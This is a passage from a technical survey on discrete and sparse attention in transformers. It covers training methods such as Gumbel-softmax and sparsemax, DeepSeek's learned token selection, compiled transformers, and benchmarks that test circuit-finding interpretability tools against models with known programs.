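In the example, raising the second score increases the output at a rate of $0.32 \times 0.68 \approx 0.22$, and raising the first decreases it at a rate of 0.17. The workarounds for hard attention are all attempts to recover this kind of signal.

### Sampling and straight-through estimates

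One approach comes from reinforcement learning, where it goes by the name of policy gradients. The head draws a position at random, using the softmax weights as probabilities. The loss on a single draw still has no useful derivative, but the average loss over many draws does, because changing the scores changes how often each position comes up. If $L(j)$ is the loss when the head draws position $j$, then

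$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(j)\, \nabla \log \alpha_j\right]$$

Suppose the loss is 0 for position 2 and 1 for the others. The exact derivative of the average loss with respect to the first score is +0.17. A single draw gives an estimate of +0.47 if position 1 comes up, 0 for position 2, and −0.53 for position 3 or 4. The estimates are right on average, but any one of them can easily have the wrong sign. The noise gets worse when hundreds of heads draw at once, because a single loss is used to evaluate all of their choices. Throughout this kind of training, attention is discrete and only the probabilities used to draw each choice are continuous.

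A straight-through estimate avoids the noise. The model uses hard attention to compute its output, but the training program calculates the gradient as if the weights had come from softmax. In the example, the update raises the second score even though the output is 0. The finished model needs no conversion because it used hard attention throughout training. However, the estimate is biased. With a squared error of $(\mathrm{output}-1)^2$, the slope of the loss is −2 at the hard output of 0 and about −1.35 at the soft output of 0.32. The method multiplies −2 by softmax's derivatives, and the product is not the gradient of either the hard model or the soft one.

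### Gumbel-softmax with a falling temperature

Gumbel-softmax also starts from random draws, but moves the randomness out of the gradient's way. It adds to each score an independent random number $g_j = -\ln(-\ln u_j)$, with $u_j$ uniform between 0 and 1. The position with the highest noisy score is then an exact draw from the softmax probabilities. Since the noise does not depend on the model's weights, the only remaining obstacle is the maximum, and the method replaces that with a softmax at temperature $T$:

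$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{(s_j + g_j)/T}}{\sum_m e^{(s_m + g_m)/T}}$$

Suppose the noise is $(0.1,\ 0.9,\ -0.3,\ 0.4)$, which makes the noisy scores 2.1, 2.4, 0.2 and −0.6. At $T=3$ the weights are 0.33, 0.36, 0.17 and 0.13. At $T=0.1$, position 2 has a weight of 0.95 and position 1 has the rest. At $T=0.01$, position 2 has almost all the weight.

The temperature also controls the gradient. The derivative of the weight on position 2 with respect to its own score is $\alpha_2(1-\alpha_2)/T$. This is about 0.08 at $T=3$ and 0.45 at $T=0.1$, but only about $10^{-11}$ at $T=0.01$. If two positions were exactly tied at $T=0.01$, it would be 25. At low temperatures, most choices therefore get almost no gradient while a few near-ties get very large ones, so designers start with a high temperature and lower it slowly.

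Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, used this method to train transformers that convert directly into Python code. They lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, multiplying it by the same factor at every step. They also used Gumbel-softmax to choose which variables each head reads as its query, key and value, and which key value matches each query value. After training, they kept the most probable option for each choice and switched to true hard attention. Each feed-forward layer became a lookup table, and only the final classifier kept continuous weights.

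In their view of the same problem, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, object that Gumbel-softmax often gets stuck in poor solutions and does not enforce strict sparsity. They blend it with a noisy version of sparsemax:

$$p = (1-a)\,p_{\mathrm{soft}} + a\,p_{\mathrm{sparse}}, \qquad a = \frac{10 - T}{10 - 0.1}$$

The temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, again by a constant factor. Halfway through training it is 1, so the blend is already 91% sparsemax, and the model spends the second half mostly settling choices it explored in the first. The finished model's pointers are discrete, but the numbers they retrieve can be any real values, and the arithmetic on those numbers stays continuous.

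### Sparsemax and entmax

Sparsemax needs neither noise nor a temperature, because it has an exact gradient almost everywhere. If $k$ positions survive the threshold, raising one survivor's score increases its own weight at a rate of $1 - 1/k$ and lowers each other survivor's weight at a rate of $1/k$. In the example, positions 1 and 2 survive with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and both rates are one half. The model uses the same attention function after training as during it, selecting a discrete set of survivors but giving them continuous weights.

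Position 3 has zero weight and zero gradient. If the head should have attended to it, no gradient directly raises its score, though updates made for other reasons may happen to raise it. If the top score leads by 1 or more, only one position keeps a nonzero weight. The rate $1 - 1/k$ is then zero, and the head gets no more training signal than under hard attention.

Entmax is a family of rules with a parameter that runs from 1, which gives softmax, to 2, which gives sparsemax. At 1.5 the rule is

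$$\alpha_j = \max(0,\ s_j/2 - \tau)^2$$

with $\tau$ again chosen to make the weights sum to 1. The example gives 0.67, 0.32, 0.005 and 0. Position 3 survives here, barely, and its gradient shrinks gradually as its weight approaches zero instead of stopping abruptly.

| Method | Attention in the finished model | What stays continuous | Main weakness in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | one position | the probabilities behind the draws | noisy estimates |
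| Straight-through | one position | only the gradient calculation | biased estimates |
| Gumbel-softmax | one position, after a final conversion | the weights until that conversion | the converted model may behave differently |
| Sparsemax, entmax | a few positions | the weights among survivors | no direct signal to dropped positions |

### What sparsemax costs at GPT-2 size

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) compared sparsemax with softmax in ordinary language modelling. The models were the size of GPT-2 small and shared a tokenizer, context length and training pipeline on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The loss on held-out text was 3.1340 with softmax and 3.1973 with sparsemax. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty, was 6.5% higher with sparsemax, at about 24.5 compared with 23.0. On WikiText-103,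 a set of Wikipedia articles, it was 5.2% higher, at 55.72 compared with 52.98.

This performance loss seems modest, at least for a designer who strongly wants exact zeros, as Somani did as part of making a circuit provable. But the table gives one figure per model, with no spread over repeated runs, and an average over all tokens could hide a larger loss on tasks where softmax is stronger, such as counting. The figures also cover only sparse attention. A model restricted to one position per head would presumably lose more.

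### How many positions, which one in a tie, and where to look when nothing matches

Friedman and colleagues let each head attend to only one position to make the model easier to read. If a head copies a single category, its output is also a category, and a reader can list every value it may take. They also tried matching rules that pair a query value with several key values, which performed similarly but made the models harder to understand. Counting needed a separate kind of head that adds up all matches. Without it, accuracy at counting each letter's occurrences fell from 100% to 83%. Zhang and colleagues ran into the same limit on a task that requires the running average of a sequence, so they kept soft attention for that task.

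Ties are common when scores are yes-or-no matches. Friedman and colleagues make the head choose the closest match by multiplying each score by a factor that shrinks with distance. In a model that reads only earlier tokens, the closest match is the rightmost one, which is also the tie rule that gives unique-hard attention more power under a strict mask. The model could instead learn a ranking of all possible key values for each query value. That could express more, but anyone reading the head would have to check the whole ranking to predict a single choice.

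A head also needs somewhere to direct its attention when no token matches, because attention weights sum to 1 under both softmax and hard attention. Friedman and colleagues make the first token the default. Heads in ordinary models seem to learn something similar. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which 47% of attention went to the first token. Adding gates that can scale down a head's output reduced this to under 5%.

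Some recent models change the attention rule itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes adding a learned number $e^{z}$ to the denominator of each head's softmax. With $z = 3$, the four weights in the example shrink to 0.22, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.01, a total of 0.41, and with a larger $z$ the head can attend to almost nothing. A low total therefore shows that the head is attending to little. When a head instead attends to the first token by default, a weight of 1 on that token may mean either that the head found no match or that it is using the token's content, and the attention pattern alone doesn't show which.

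### How failure shows

A relaxed model can solve a task in a way that its discrete version can't. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two positions whose values are 0 and 1. Later layers may have learned to use the output of 0.4, but after conversion they receive 0. Zhang and colleagues tracked the gap between the two versions during training, measured as the loss with hard choices minus the loss with soft ones. The soft loss fell first, and the gap closed somewhat later, as the model's choices of which variables to read settled. Stopping training when the soft loss flattens could therefore produce a discrete model that performs much worse than the relaxed one.

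Slower cooling lowers the training error. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on a task that simulates a spring, giving it more heads and layers than it needed. When they lengthened the cooling from 25 passes through the data to 50 and then 100, the training error fell from $3.7 \times 10^{-3}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and then $3.9 \times 10^{-7}$. They attribute the difference to redundant parts of the model, which compete for the same role and need time to settle.

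Heads can also get stuck on one position. As the gradients above show, once a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, either at low temperature or with a clear lead under sparsemax, it gets almost no gradient to shift that weight. A stuck head may not matter, since the rest of the model may not use its output. Zhang and colleagues found heads whose patterns fitted no simple rule. When they traced the computation, they found that either nothing later in the model used these heads' output or their contribution was negligible.

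In the most troubling failure, a solution exists but training never finds it. Friedman and colleagues studied this by training models to reverse a string of up to 16 symbols. A version of the reversal program from the first section solves this task with two layers of one head each. The first head finds the length, a feed-forward layer does the subtraction, and the second head fetches the symbol. The researchers set some parts of this solution by hand, started the others at random, and trained three models in each condition.

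| Part that started at random | Accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23%, 24%, 24% |
| Only the feed-forward layer's arithmetic and the final classifier | 99.9%, 99.9%, 81% |
| As above, plus which variables the feed-forward layer reads | 95%, 94%, 95% |
| As above the third row, plus which variables the first head reads | 36%, 44%, 42% |
| As above the third row, plus the first head's matching rule | 99%, 84%, 78% |
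| As above the third row, plus which variables the second head reads | 17%, 14%, 20% |
| As above the third row, plus the second head's matching rule | 38%, 40%, 19% |

In each of the last five rows, only the arithmetic, the classifier and the named part started at random. The model learned the arithmetic easily once the attention was in place. Starting one head's choice of variables at random was enough to ruin the result, even though the model could represent the solution. This is probably because each head is useful only if the other already does its part, so neither gets a clear signal first. Softmax models seem to have a milder form of this problem, since those in the previous section failed to learn chains of two or three lookups.

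### Learned selection in deployed models

Some of the largest open language models now make discrete choices in their attention, for reasons of cost. DeepSeek introduced its version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in 2025. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains, each layer has a small extra network, the indexer, which scores every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\, \max(0,\ q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

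The sum runs over the indexer's own heads. The indexer's queries, keys and weights are separate from those of the main attention. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary softmax attention to them. All the main attention heads in the layer share this selection.

DeepSeek's training method avoids sending any gradient through the selection. The company started from a finished model with full attention, froze it, and trained only the indexer to predict the main heads' summed attention. This took 2.1 billion tokens of text. DeepSeek then turned on the selection and trained both the indexer and the main model for another 944 billion tokens. The indexer still learned only to match the main attention, while the main model learned only to predict text, so the indexer never learned directly which tokens would reduce the prediction loss. In this second stage, the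 indexer's target covered only the selected tokens, so it got no direct correction for wrongly excluding a token, much as under sparsemax.

DeepSeek compared an experimental sparse model with its predecessor, which had the same architecture apart from the selection, and found no substantial loss on benchmarks with short or long texts. User ratings were close, and the sparse model scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. The sparse model had also had more training, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the selection.

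Later systems keep fewer entries. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 among the other models that use DeepSeek's method, and DeepSeek itself has revised it twice:

| Model | Entries each query selects | What one entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 | one token |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 512 | a blend of neighbouring tokens, one entry per four tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,024 | the same |
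| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 512 | two tokens in the lower half of the model, one in the upper half |

The V4 and V4.1 models also attend to the latest 128 tokens directly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash used sparse attention from the start of training. On LongBench-V2, a test of long-text understanding, the base versions of V3.2, V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash scored 40.2, 44.7 and 45.2. V4-Flash did worse than V3.2 on some tests of code and mathematics. These models also differ in size and training data, so the scores show that strong models can work with such selection but don't isolate its effect.

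### Cheaper, but no easier to read

For the last token of a 128,000-token text, selection cuts the number of tokens the main attention reads by a factor of about 64. The indexer still scores all 128,000. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the indexer's computation therefore grows with the square of the text length in every layer. Adjacent layers select largely the same tokens, so V4.1-Flash computes a new selection in only 8 of the 38 layers that use one, and the other 30 reuse one already computed.

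The selection lets a reader rule out most positions in a long text for a given attention step, because the excluded entries take no part in that step, as *HiSparse* (2026) notes. But the heads spread continuous weights over everything that remains. In V4.1-Flash, 64 heads in each of 38 layers attend to 512 selected entries and 128 recent tokens, which makes about 1.6 million positive weights for every token the model writes. Unique-hard attention would have one pointer per head, or about 2,400 in total.

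As in the GPT-2-size example in the first section, a position that one layer excludes can still influence the result through another layer. Two layers of V3.2 could already draw on more positions than the text contains. In V4, excluded text can have an influence even more directly, because the layers with selection alternate with layers that attend to a compressed version of the whole text. V4 also blends tokens into each entry, so a selected entry no longer identifies a single token.

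The indexer also has to be explained, because its scores come from learned vectors that are as opaque as those of the main attention. The scores summarise what all the heads attend to together, so they don't reveal which head attends to a token or why. The selected tokens may also depend on the software that runs the model. *AttentionIndex* (2026), for example, describes faster search methods that approximate the exact selection, and evaluates them by the share of the top entries they recover.

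For a prompt shorter than 2,048 tokens, V3.2's indexer excludes nothing at all, and what is left to read is ordinary softmax attention.

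## Compiled transformers: testing the reading tools on models with known programs

Researchers who explain a trained transformer have no known program to check their explanation against. A compiled transformer's weights come from a written program instead of training, so researchers can run a circuit-finding tool on the model and compare the result with the program.

### From a program to weights

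*Tracr* describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer, apart from the rescaling between layers, which it leaves out. The following short program computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x's:

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The compiler first lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. It then reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. A categorical variable gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0s elsewhere (a one-hot code). A numerical variable gets one dimension, which holds the number. In this example, 12 of the stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, mainly the letters and positions, and the other two hold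 `is_x` and `fraction`.

The `is_x` line becomes a feed-forward layer that writes 1 for an x and 0 for any other letter, so the input "xacx" gives 1, 0, 0, 1.

The `select` line becomes the matrix that compares queries with keys. Positions have a one-hot code, so the query at position $i$ picks out one row of this matrix and the key at position $j$ picks out one column. The compiler can therefore write the program's yes-or-no test into the matrix as 1s and 0s. It then multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax. A marker at the start of the input gets a score of 50, so the head attends to it only when no letter passes the test.

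At the second position of "xacx", the scores are 50 for the marker, 100 for the first two letters and 0 for the last two. Softmax gives each of the first two letters a weight of one half and the marker about $10^{-22}$. The full attention matrix, leaving out the marker, is:

| Position | x | a | c | x | `fraction` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
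| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The zeros are actually tiny positive numbers, but in practice this is average-hard attention. The value and output matrices copy the weighted average of `is_x` into the dimension for `fraction`. In the last row, the average is $(1+0+0+1)/4$.

Some RASP programs are harder to turn into attention heads. Suppose a head should select every position that passes test A or test B. Adding the scores for the two tests gives 2 to positions that pass both and 1 to positions that pass only one. When the scores are multiplied by 100, softmax puts all the weight on the positions that pass both. *Tracr* proves that, apart from special cases, no choice of scores solves this problem when the variables keep separate dimensions. The programmer has to merge the variables first, which turns two variables with ten values each into one with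 100 dimensions.

### Squeezing the variables together

Trained models probably don't reserve separate dimensions for each variable. To imitate them, *Tracr* trained one matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions and kept all other weights fixed. Each layer reads from the smaller stream and writes to it through this matrix. Training penalised wrong outputs and any difference from the original model's vectors after each layer.

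The fraction program worked about as well with only 6 of its 14 dimensions. In the matrix learned with 8 dimensions, the variables the program needs, which are the letter x, `is_x` and `fraction`, mostly had their own dimensions. The other letters disappeared, since the result doesn't depend on whether a letter is an a or a c. The positions were in overlapping directions, which is superposition. The letter x and `is_x` also shared some space, probably because they carry nearly the same information.

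The compressed model still outputs the right fractions, so its head presumably still averages evenly over the letters so far, and a plot of its attention would show nearly the same triangle as the table above. But the vectors are harder to read. A reader can find the current position in the original model by looking for the 1 among the position dimensions, whereas a single number in the compressed model may mix parts of several positions, and the reader needs the compression matrix to separate them. Trained models don't come with such a matrix, so discrete attention alone would not make them legible.

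Compression changed a model compiled from a sorting program more. The program works out each number's place in the sorted order and moves the number there. The compressed model was still almost perfectly accurate, but its vectors after each layer had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones (1 would mean the same direction). The original model uses a one-hot code for the target place, while the compressed one seems to store it as a single number. The original program is then no longer a reliable answer key, and a tool that correctly described the compressed model could be marked wrong.

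### Compilers for longer programs

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a compiler that can handle larger programs than Tracr can. When a step combines several variables, Tracr needs a table entry for every combination of their values. Checking whether five letters spell one of 1,000 words would take $26^5$ entries, about 11.9 million. ALTA stores only the rules that matter, in this case 1,000. It also allows loops by using the same weights in every layer.

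Its parity program computes running parities, as a model can do with written steps, but does so internally, one position per layer. On 101, two layers produce 1, 1, 0, and the last value is the answer. The number of layers grows with the input's length, so this does not contradict the proof that unique-hard attention cannot compute parity with a fixed number of layers.

The compiled models were right on every test. They computed parity, added numbers of up to 50 digits, and solved SCAN, a benchmark in which models turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The SCAN program has more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of variable values, but its feed-forward layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. The program can take up to 512 layers to run.

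Ordinary training did not produce these programs. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on parity with inputs of up to 20 bits. The models could handle somewhat longer inputs, but not inputs with more 1s than they had seen in training. They behaved as if they counted the 1s and looked up whether the total was odd. The step-by-step program generalised to longer inputs when the researchers compiled the attention heads and trained the feed-forward layers to reproduce each intermediate step. This complicates the use of compiled models as test cases, because a program that training would not produce may be a poor substitute for the programs that trained models learn.

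In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) went further by compiling lists of condition-and-action rules into a transformer that uses only discrete attention. They know what every connection in it is for. Their rule language can express any computation, so a model can be legible in this sense without being limited in what it can compute, although someone still has to write the rules.

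### More realistic weights around a known circuit

The main objection to testing tools on compiled models is that the models are too easy. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the weights in a Tracr model are zero and none of its features are in superposition. A tool could pass the tests by relying on these properties, which trained models lack. *Tracr* itself recommends treating such tests as a minimum bar.

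Gupta and colleagues respond with semi-synthetic models, which are trained by gradient descent but must keep a known circuit. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow RASP programs. The training method pairs each part of the program with a part of the model and checks the pairs by swapping activations between inputs.

For example, suppose the fraction program runs on "xacx", but with the values of `is_x` from a run on "ccxc". Those values are 0, 0, 1, 0, so the program outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. The new model also runs on "xacx", but with the output of the matching feed-forward layer replaced by the output from the model's own run on "ccxc". Training penalises the model if its answer differs from the program's.

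With this check alone, the model can still compute part of the answer in components that match nothing in the program. The stricter version used for InterpBench therefore also swaps those components' activations and penalises any change in the answer. Components outside the intended circuit often affected the output without this addition, but their effect was close to zero once it was included.

The resulting semi-synthetic models look much more like trained models than compiled ones do. For one task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in a feed-forward layer with that of a normally trained model. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the semi-synthetic one. They also ran a circuit-finding method called ACDC at a range of settings and overwrote the components it rejected. The remaining accuracy of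 the semi-synthetic models had a correlation of 0.80 with that of normally trained models, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. In most tasks, ACDC scored at least as well on the compiled version as on the semi-synthetic one, which supports the objection that compiled models make the tools look better than they are.

Semi-synthetic training resolves only part of the objection. Each model does one small task, so it has too few features to test how well the tools work under superposition. The training also enforces a clean boundary between the circuit and the rest of the model, and real models may not have such a boundary. When Gupta and colleagues examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, some components outside it had more effect on the output than some inside it.

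The known circuits also have limitations. In the model for the fraction task, replacing all activations outside the circuit with their averages left none of the answers within 0.05 of the correct value, and only 84% within 0.25. The outside components seem to contribute a constant amount that the rest of the model relies on. The circuit also specifies only which heads and feed-forward layers take part. Training does not constrain how a head divides the computation between choosing positions and transforming what it reads, so a semi-synthetic model can use soft attention where its program has a discrete choice. InterpBench can therefore test whether a tool finds the right heads, but not whether it correctly describes what they attend to.

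### How much of the circuit the tools find

ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and discards those whose removal makes little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and a variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several points to make the estimates more accurate. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the model as possible while preserving the behaviour.

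Earlier comparisons had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On 16 InterpBench models, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC was clearly better than the version of subnetwork probing that masks whole components ($p \approx 0.0004$), and that EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Plain EAP did badly. However, these semi-synthetic models had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them until they made no errors. The small gradients may have put EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage they would not have on ordinary models.

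Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran these methods on 16 test models, 15 of them from InterpBench. The table below gives the median scores. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. For the other two scores, each method had to select a circuit no larger than the true one.

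| Method | AUROC | Share of named connections that are correct | Share of true connections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 60% | 59% |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | 0.855 | 50% | 47% |

The first column looks much better than the other two because true circuits are small. The median circuit contained 5.7% of the model's connections, which in a model with 260 connections means 15 true ones and 245 others. With an AUROC of 0.975, about six of the others outrank a typical true connection, and six wrong entries are a lot in a list of 15.

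The ranking of the methods also depends on how researchers score them. When Tan and colleagues calculated AUROC from circuits of ten fixed sizes instead of from every possible cut-off, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC fell behind two new methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) broke down the errors of three methods on 16 InterpBench models. Between 72% and 81% of the errors were true connections that the method had missed. For safety, missing a true connection is probably worse than including a false one, because the missing connection could be the one that matters in an unusual case.

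InterpBench is also less varied than its 86 models suggest. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 of them because they had the same circuits as eight others. The team also tried to extend the benchmark by training semi-synthetic models for 30 more programs, but 21 of these models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In an ordinary trained model, researchers can't count correct connections. They usually rely on ablation and give each circuit a faithfulness score for how closely its output probabilities match the intact model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the higher-scoring of two circuits of the same size is the better one. They counted a circuit as better if, on new prompts, it gave the intact model's answer more often or, in a task comparing years, gave a correct answer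 more often.

They compared circuits found by four methods, both in InterpBench models and in pretrained language models where earlier researchers had identified a circuit. The table shows how often the score preferred the worse circuit.

| What replaces the activations outside the circuit | InterpBench | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average activations | 12.0% | 27.6% |
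| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping some of the connections in a known circuit for others. When the score wrongly ranked a rival above the known circuit, the rival was often only slightly worse. With replacement activations from another prompt, the median loss on InterpBench was half a percentage point of agreement with the intact model, compared with almost 14 points with zeros. In one InterpBench model, using zeros led to a rival being ranked above the known circuit in 72% of comparisons, and these rivals were worse by 61 points on average. This may be partly because the training for InterpBench models swaps activations between inputs and never sets them to zero. But the pretrained models had more wrong choices with every kind of replacement, so the problem is not limited to the benchmark.

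Geng and colleagues suggest that the score errs because overwriting the rest of the model changes the circuit's inputs, which affects some circuits more than others. They took 100 cases where the score had ranked the worse circuit higher and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. In 96 of them, the score then ranked the better circuit higher, including on prompts they had not used to choose which activations to restore. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per case, so the result shows that overwriting activations can cause the error, but not that a typical restoration would correct it.

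Known programs can also show whether a tool distinguishes models that behave alike but work differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They used InterpBench's training technique to make 100 models from each program, all at least 96% accurate. Their test compares the models' internal vectors and gives a score near 1 if it cannot distinguish two sets of models. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

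### Installing a known component

Compiling programs into transformers could also help engineers build safer systems. If they can write a program for part of a task, they could compile it and install it in a larger trained model. Nobody would then need to work out what that part does. Shaw and colleagues suggest this for arithmetic and for heads that continue repeated patterns. *Tracr* proposes checking explanations of a trained model by replacing components with compiled ones, and cites an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer that had learned modular addition. Replacing some of its components with hand-written versions could even improve its performance, which is good evidence that their explanation was right. Researchers have also installed a single programmed head in GPT-2, as a later section describes.

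Putting a compiled component inside a trained model does not explain the rest of the model. A compiled adder returns the correct sum of the numbers it receives, but the trained layers have to find those numbers in the text and convert them to the adder's input format. If those layers keep their variables in superposition, this conversion is a learned step that someone would have to explain. Later layers may also fail to use the sum, or use a less reliable method of addition that the model learned elsewhere.

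The approach is also limited to tasks that people can already program. Neither compiler can express a probability distribution over next words, which is what a language model outputs. People can write exact rules for adding numbers or matching brackets, but not for recognising a dangerous request or a misleading answer. A safety engineer would most want a known component for tasks like these last two.

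## Getting a readable program out of a trained transformer

A compiler such as *Tracr* turns a program into weights. Researchers have also tried the reverse, turning trained weights into a program, which would work even for tasks that nobody has written a program for. One approach constrains the transformer so that whatever it learns is a program in a known language. The other starts from an ordinary transformer with soft attention and looks for a program in it. If only the first approach gave readable programs, that would be good evidence that discrete attention makes models easier to read.

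### Models that are programs from the start

Transformer Programs are the models that Friedman and colleagues trained with Gumbel-softmax and converted to Python. Three constraints make the conversion exact.

The first keeps variables separate. In a standard transformer, all layers add to the same vector, whereas each head in a Transformer Program appends its output as a new variable with its own dimensions. The model starts with two variables, the token and its position. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, it ends with $2 + LH$ variables, plus any that the feed-forward layers add. Each variable has a fixed number of possible values and a one-hot code, so superposition cannot occur. A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value.

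The second constraint is a one-to-one matching rule. A table lists, for each query value, the one key value the head looks for. The third is hard attention, where the head attends only to the nearest match, or to the first token if nothing matches. Three variable names and one short table therefore fully describe a head's behavior.

The simplest example had two layers of one head each. Its input alternates letters and numbers, as in a1b2b2a. At each letter, the model should output the number that followed the same letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. The learned program made no errors on the test set. In simplified form it is:

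```
previous = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, rule_1), tokens)
answer   = aggregate(select_closest(previous, tokens, rule_2), tokens)

rule_1: position 2 looks for position 1, 3 for 2, 4 for 3, ...
rule_2: token a looks for previous = a, b for b, c for c, d for d
```

The first head copies each position's preceding token into `previous`:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
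|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| `previous` | – | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The token at position 7 is `a`, so the second head looks for an earlier position where `previous` is `a`. It finds position 2 and copies the token there, which is `1`. If the last letter had been `c`, the head would have found no match and copied the start marker, which the classifier can treat as "unknown". Researchers had already found this two-step pattern in ordinary language models, where they call the second head an induction head.

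The code also shows that the model learned a table of individual positions where a person would write "one position back". The table doesn't cover inputs longer than ten tokens, and it wrongly matches position 9 with position 0 instead of position 8. This mistake does no harm, because position 9 is the last one and no later position reads its value, so test accuracy would never have revealed it.

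### What the longer programs look like

Friedman and colleagues then trained models on seven tasks from the original RASP paper, with inputs of at most 16 symbols for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. They shortened the resulting code by merging branches and removing unreachable ones.

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of code | After shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
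| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Count the symbols that occur equally often | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| List the symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 |

Accuracy exceeded 99% on five of the seven tasks, but fell when the researchers raised the maximum length and the number of symbols from 8 to 16. Standard transformers lost less accuracy, and in the hardest setting they led by more than 50 percentage points. The main obstacle is that training fails to find solutions the model can represent, as the reversal experiment in the section on training showed.

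The code for sorting combines many simple rules instead of implementing a sorting algorithm. Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller model with two layers of four heads, which was over 99% accurate and gave about 300 lines of Python, not counting the classifier's weights. One head attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and to a 4 from positions further along. Finding a 1 makes the model more likely to output 1 in the first or second place, and finding a 4 makes it more likely to output 4 in the third to sixth. The classifier adds up the effects of many such rules. Each rule is easy to understand, but a reader who wants to predict the output has to do the addition too. A two-layer RASP program with one head per layer can sort properly, so the task doesn't require such long code.

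Other parts of the learned code are much clearer. In the program for two types of brackets, one head copies the previous symbol, and a lookup table outputs the code 13 if adjacent round and curly brackets don't match, as in "(}". A head in the next layer attends to a 13 and copies it to later positions, which marks the rest of the string as invalid.

The method also worked on ordinary text. In named-entity recognition, a model labels the names of people, organisations and places, here in news articles. The Transformer Program had an F1 score, which combines the share of labelled names that are correct with the share of true names found, of 76.1. A standard transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. Both transformers were small and had only about 14,000 training sentences, so the constraints may have helped by preventing overfitting. On four text classification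 tasks, the program was within a point of the standard transformer on three and three points behind on the other. But a method that ignores word order also came within about two points on those three, so they hardly test attention.

The program for labeling names describes each word by four variables with 32 possible values each. One head copies a variable from the previous word. If the copied value is the one shared by "at" and "In", the model becomes more likely to label the current word as a place. This makes sense, but "Saturday" and "match" also have that value. Separating discrete variables therefore removes superposition but doesn't guarantee that each value stands for a single concept.

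### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make these models more accurate and their programs shorter. They introduced the blend of Gumbel-softmax and sparsemax that Zhang and colleagues later used for training. The heads can also attend in two ways. One uses a table as before, and the other gives every possible key a score, which can express degrees of similarity. A small network sets a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 that mixes them:

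$$A = g\,A_{\text{table}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}$$

The gate depends on how much the table's attention differs from a reference pattern, which itself adapts during training.

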